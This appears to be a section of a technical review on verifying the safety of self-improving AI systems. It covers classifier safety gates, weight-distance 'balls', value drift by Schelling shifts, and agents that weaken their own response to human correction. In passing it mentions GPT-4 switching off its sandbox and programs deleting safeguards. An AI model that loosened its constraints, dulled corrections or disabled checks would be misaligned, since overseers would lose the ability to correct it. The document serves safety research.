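Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a safety test can work for an unlimited number of rewrites. Let δₙ be its false acceptance rate at rewrite n and TPRₙ its true positive rate. The test should meet two conditions:

```
δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …         is finite      (bounded total risk)
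TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + …   is infinite    (unbounded total improvement)
```

The first condition leaves some chance that the program never accepts a harmful rewrite. The second means that it never stops accepting good ones, as long as they keep coming.

Scrivens proves that a classifier, a test that sorts rewrites into safe and unsafe by their features, cannot meet both conditions if δₙ falls at least as fast as c/n^p for some p greater than 1. The main step is the inequality

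TPRₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β

where C and β are constants and β is between 0 and 1. A stricter test therefore accepts fewer good rewrites too. If β is 0.75 and δₙ is 0.01/n², the limit on TPRₙ falls in proportion to 1/n^1.5. Those limits add up to a finite number, so the program eventually stops improving.

The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe rewrites overlap, so no set of features belongs only to safe ones. It also assumes that rewrites vary continuously, as small changes to a network's weights do, and that the two groups do not become much easier to tell apart over time.

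A second theorem gives the most a classifier can achieve over a limited number of rewrites. Scrivens illustrates it with safe and unsafe rewrites whose features follow two bell curves, one standard deviation apart. In each row below, the false acceptance rates add up to 1. The last column assumes that every proposal is good.

| Rewrites proposed | False acceptance rate for each | Most that the test can accept, on average |
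|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 87 |

### Staying close to a safe version

Scrivens proposes accepting only versions that are close to one already known to be safe. The known version must have a safety margin m, and the designers need an upper bound L on how much behaviour can change per unit of change in the weights. Any version whose weights are within a distance of m/L from those of the known version is then also safe. In one simulation, a network steered a robot past obstacles, and the robot never came closer to them than 0.326 units. With L estimated at 44.57, the safe distance between the weights was 0.326/44.57, or about 0.0073.

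When the program reaches the edge of this region, or "ball", the designers test the current version thoroughly and draw a new ball around it. The program can then keep improving, in principle without ever accepting an unsafe version.

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) compared the ball with 18 classifiers on the robot task, and every classifier failed. One accepted 37% of harmful changes and 42% of good ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Another, retrained every 50 steps, accepted almost nothing. The ball accepted 500 changes in a row without an error.

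The comparison favours the ball, however, because the classifiers were tested on changes about 30 times as large. At that size, the ball would accept fewer than one change in a million. Most of the classifiers also had a roughly constant false acceptance rate, and any test with a roughly constant rate above zero fails the first condition.

Scrivens then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, for 200 steps. Of these, 79% fell within the ball and needed no further testing. Each of the other 42 steps triggered a safety check with 10 harmful prompts, and the model passed every time. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks and was still failing at the end. The method worked as designed both times, but the shorter check missed the failures.

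The value of L was also only an estimate. With a limit that Scrivens could prove, a model of this size could take about two training steps before the next check. Estimates can be wrong, and in a simulation of a robot arm with obstacles, one run in five accepted 6 unsafe versions in 400 checks.

### How far the assumptions fit real systems

The theory fits retrained weights better than edits to source code. Scrivens lists several cases that the impossibility theorem does not cover, including changes that come in separate steps. Source code edits are of this kind, so the theorem does not directly apply to the heater program or the Darwin Gödel Machine. The ball does not help with source code either, because deleting the age check changes only a few lines, and a small difference between two texts does not limit how differently the programs behave.

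Scrivens also accepts that a classifier may be good enough for 100 rewrites or fewer, if the designers can tolerate some risk. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run had 80 rounds. Even for an endless series, a classifier can in principle meet both conditions if its false acceptance rate falls more slowly, for example in proportion to 1/(n·(ln n)²), but the limits for finite numbers of rewrites still apply.

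A more important assumption is that the test never gets much better evidence. In the bell-curve example, the separation between safe and unsafe rewrites grows with the square root of the number of independent measurements. With about 23 times as many measurements, the test could accept half of all good rewrites instead of 0.009%, while keeping the false acceptance rate at one in a million. But extra measurements help only if they reflect the relevant harm. A million more runs with a working sensor would provide no evidence about the age check.

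The overlap assumption also weakens the contrast between classifiers and the ball. Any set of weights is either safe or unsafe, so overlap can arise only when a test uses a summary, such as the average size of the weights, that safe and unsafe versions share. The ball avoids this problem by using the exact weights and a known safe version. A classifier with the same information could apply the same rule. Some of the 18 classifiers received all 240 of the robot network's weights, so they probably failed because 1,000 examples were too few to learn from, a case the theorem does not cover.

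Drawing new balls also removes a protection for unrecognised safeguards. A single ball around the original version limits how much any behaviour that varies smoothly with the weights can change, including behaviours nobody has listed, but the designers check each new centre only for the properties they know about. By the end of its 200 steps, Qwen had moved 234 times as far as the first ball allowed.

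### Gradual drift

A program can also lose a safeguard through a series of small steps, even if every step passes its test. *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification*, an essay on an online forum, describes how this might happen to an agent that starts with the right values. To improve its performance, the agent loosens a constraint to 95% of its original strictness, which it is sure is still safe. The next version is slightly less strict and sees no harm in going to 95% of its own level, which is 90.25% of the original and looser than the first version would have allowed. After 14 such steps, less than half of the original strictness remains.

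The essay calls this a Schelling shift, after the "Schelling fences" that people set for themselves to avoid sliding down a slippery slope. The first agent fails to foresee that loosening the constraint will make its successors more willing to loosen it again. Such shifts are hard to detect because their effects may not appear until many versions later, or until something unusual happens.

The heater could drift similarly without any change in its values. Suppose its acceptance test allows MAX_AGE, the oldest reading that the age check accepts, to rise by up to 5% in each rewrite. A limit of 60 seconds could then exceed an hour after 84 rewrites. This can happen when the test compares each version only with the previous one. Medical statisticians call a similar problem "bio-creep". Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jean Feng and colleagues of bio-creep in updates to medical prediction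 software. If regulators approve each update that is at most slightly worse than the last, performance can decline greatly over many updates.

A reader of the essay objected that almost any AI would want to avoid changes to its values, so people would not have to solve the problem for it. This is Omohundro's argument again. The agent in the essay already has this motive to be careful, but it goes wrong because it predicts poorly. Another reader pointed out that some drift corrects earlier mistakes. For example, a higher MAX_AGE would be right if the household bought a sensor that reported less often. The essay argues from invented examples and includes no experiment to show how often such shifts would occur.

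### Raising the score and staying correctable

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* describes a conflict between an agent's score and its ability to learn, which it calls the utility-learning tension. Suppose a program fits curves to data and can give itself more flexible curves. Each increase in flexibility lets it fit the existing data at least as well as before, so its score never drops. But a curve flexible enough to fit anything will also fit the noise, and a good fit to old data then doesn't show that it will predict new data well. The paper proves that an agent keeps its general guarantee of being able to learn from limited data if and only if the complexity of everything its rewrites could lead to has a fixed limit.

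It proposes two requirements for each rewrite. The error on separate validation data must fall by a set margin, and the new version must belong to a family of limited complexity that the designers chose in advance. With high probability, every accepted rewrite then lowers the true error by at least τ. This probability does not fall as rewrites accumulate, because the guarantee covers every member of the family at once. But since each rewrite must lower the error by at least τ, the number of rewrites is limited. If the error starts at 20%, the best possible is 5% and τ is one percentage point, the program can accept at most 15.

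This keeps errors from compounding, but only for the average error on data like the validation data. A rewrite could drop the age check and still pass if it did better on more common cases. The designers must also prevent the agent from changing the two requirements, since removing them could raise its score.

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang and colleagues extend the idea to human correction. An agent might change how it learns so that task rewards still affect it strongly but human corrections hardly do. It could perform as well as before and pass every test of its current behaviour. A score for task performance can therefore easily miss the loss of this safeguard, and other losses would be harder to repair without it.

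Their evidence is a small simulation. They trained one model up to a set limit and another to more than twice that limit, then gave both the same corrections. The models were almost equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the corrections improved the second model 12% less. The gains were only 0.50 and 0.44 percentage points and varied by more than 0.3 points between runs, so the difference could be chance.

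Wang and colleagues suggest giving every new version the same batch of corrections, measuring how far the effect carries over to new cases, and rejecting versions that respond too little. They have not tried this on a large model.

### Tests that look for safeguards

An acceptance test can catch the loss of an unrecognised safeguard if someone designs it to check for parts that are needed only rarely. One method is to cause faults deliberately. A tester who knows about disconnected sensors can unplug one, but a test system can also create faults without information about what any part is for. It could freeze, delay or remove each of the heater's three inputs (the reading, its time and the target temperature), or replace it with an extreme value. Of these 12 tests, the one that freezes the reading would expose the missing age check, provided it used a separate thermometer.

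Related work suggests that such tests help. In Shen and colleagues' study, extra crashing inputs exposed many failed repairs that the original crash test had missed. Testing single faults may not be enough, though, because some programs in the permission experiments passed all the original tests but failed on new combinations of events. The heater's 12 faults could form up to 66 pairs, and the number of pairs grows quickly in larger programs.

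A second method is to remove each part of the program in turn and rerun the tests. SkillProx does this with sections of an agent's written instructions to find text that it can delete. The same procedure could also find gaps in the tests, though this use is a proposal. If the heater passes every test without its call to `refuse()`, then either the call is useless or no test covers its purpose, and someone should find out which before the program is allowed to delete it. But when two safeguards cover the same danger, removing either one alone makes no test fail. Both then look unnecessary, and a program that deleted both would have no protection against that danger.

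Comparing each version with the first one as well as the previous one would stop the drift in MAX_AGE at the second step, when the limit reached 66 seconds, more than 5% above the original. Two measured results support staying close to the original, although neither comes from a test of this rule. Models repaired unsafe permission programs more reliably when they revised the original code instead of the current code, and Elcock and colleagues reduced changes in behaviour by penalising departures from the original model's answers.

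Comparing each rewrite with the first version becomes less useful as the program improves, because most of the differences will be intended. The first version also lacks any safeguard that the program acquired later, such as the careful editing tools that appeared in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Designers could address both problems by keeping a test for each safeguard from the day it appears, and by letting only people approve a new version to compare later rewrites against.

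The last method is to require the program to state the purpose of every part that a rewrite deletes. None of the experiments described above tested this rule, so the evidence for it is indirect. A bare warning did not noticeably reduce how often GPT-4 switched off its sandbox, while explaining what checks were for greatly improved the ones Codex wrote. But a language model can easily invent a purpose that makes a part sound dispensable. A stricter rule would also require an input for which the part changes the outcome. For the age check, that could be any old reading. Running both versions on it would show that the one with the check refuses and the one without it switches on the heater. If the program could not find such an input, the part would stay until a person had looked at it.

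Using several methods together could greatly reduce how fast errors add up. Suppose each of the four methods missed 30% of lost safeguards, independently of the others. Only 0.8% of losses would then get past all four, and the 63% risk over 1,000 rewrites would fall to about 0.8%. In practice, the methods would miss some of the same losses. If the test system could not simulate a disconnected sensor, the fault tests would not reveal the age check's purpose, no test would fail when the check was removed, and a comparison with the first version would show no difference. The only remaining protection would be the stated purpose, which would depend on someone knowing that sensors can fail.
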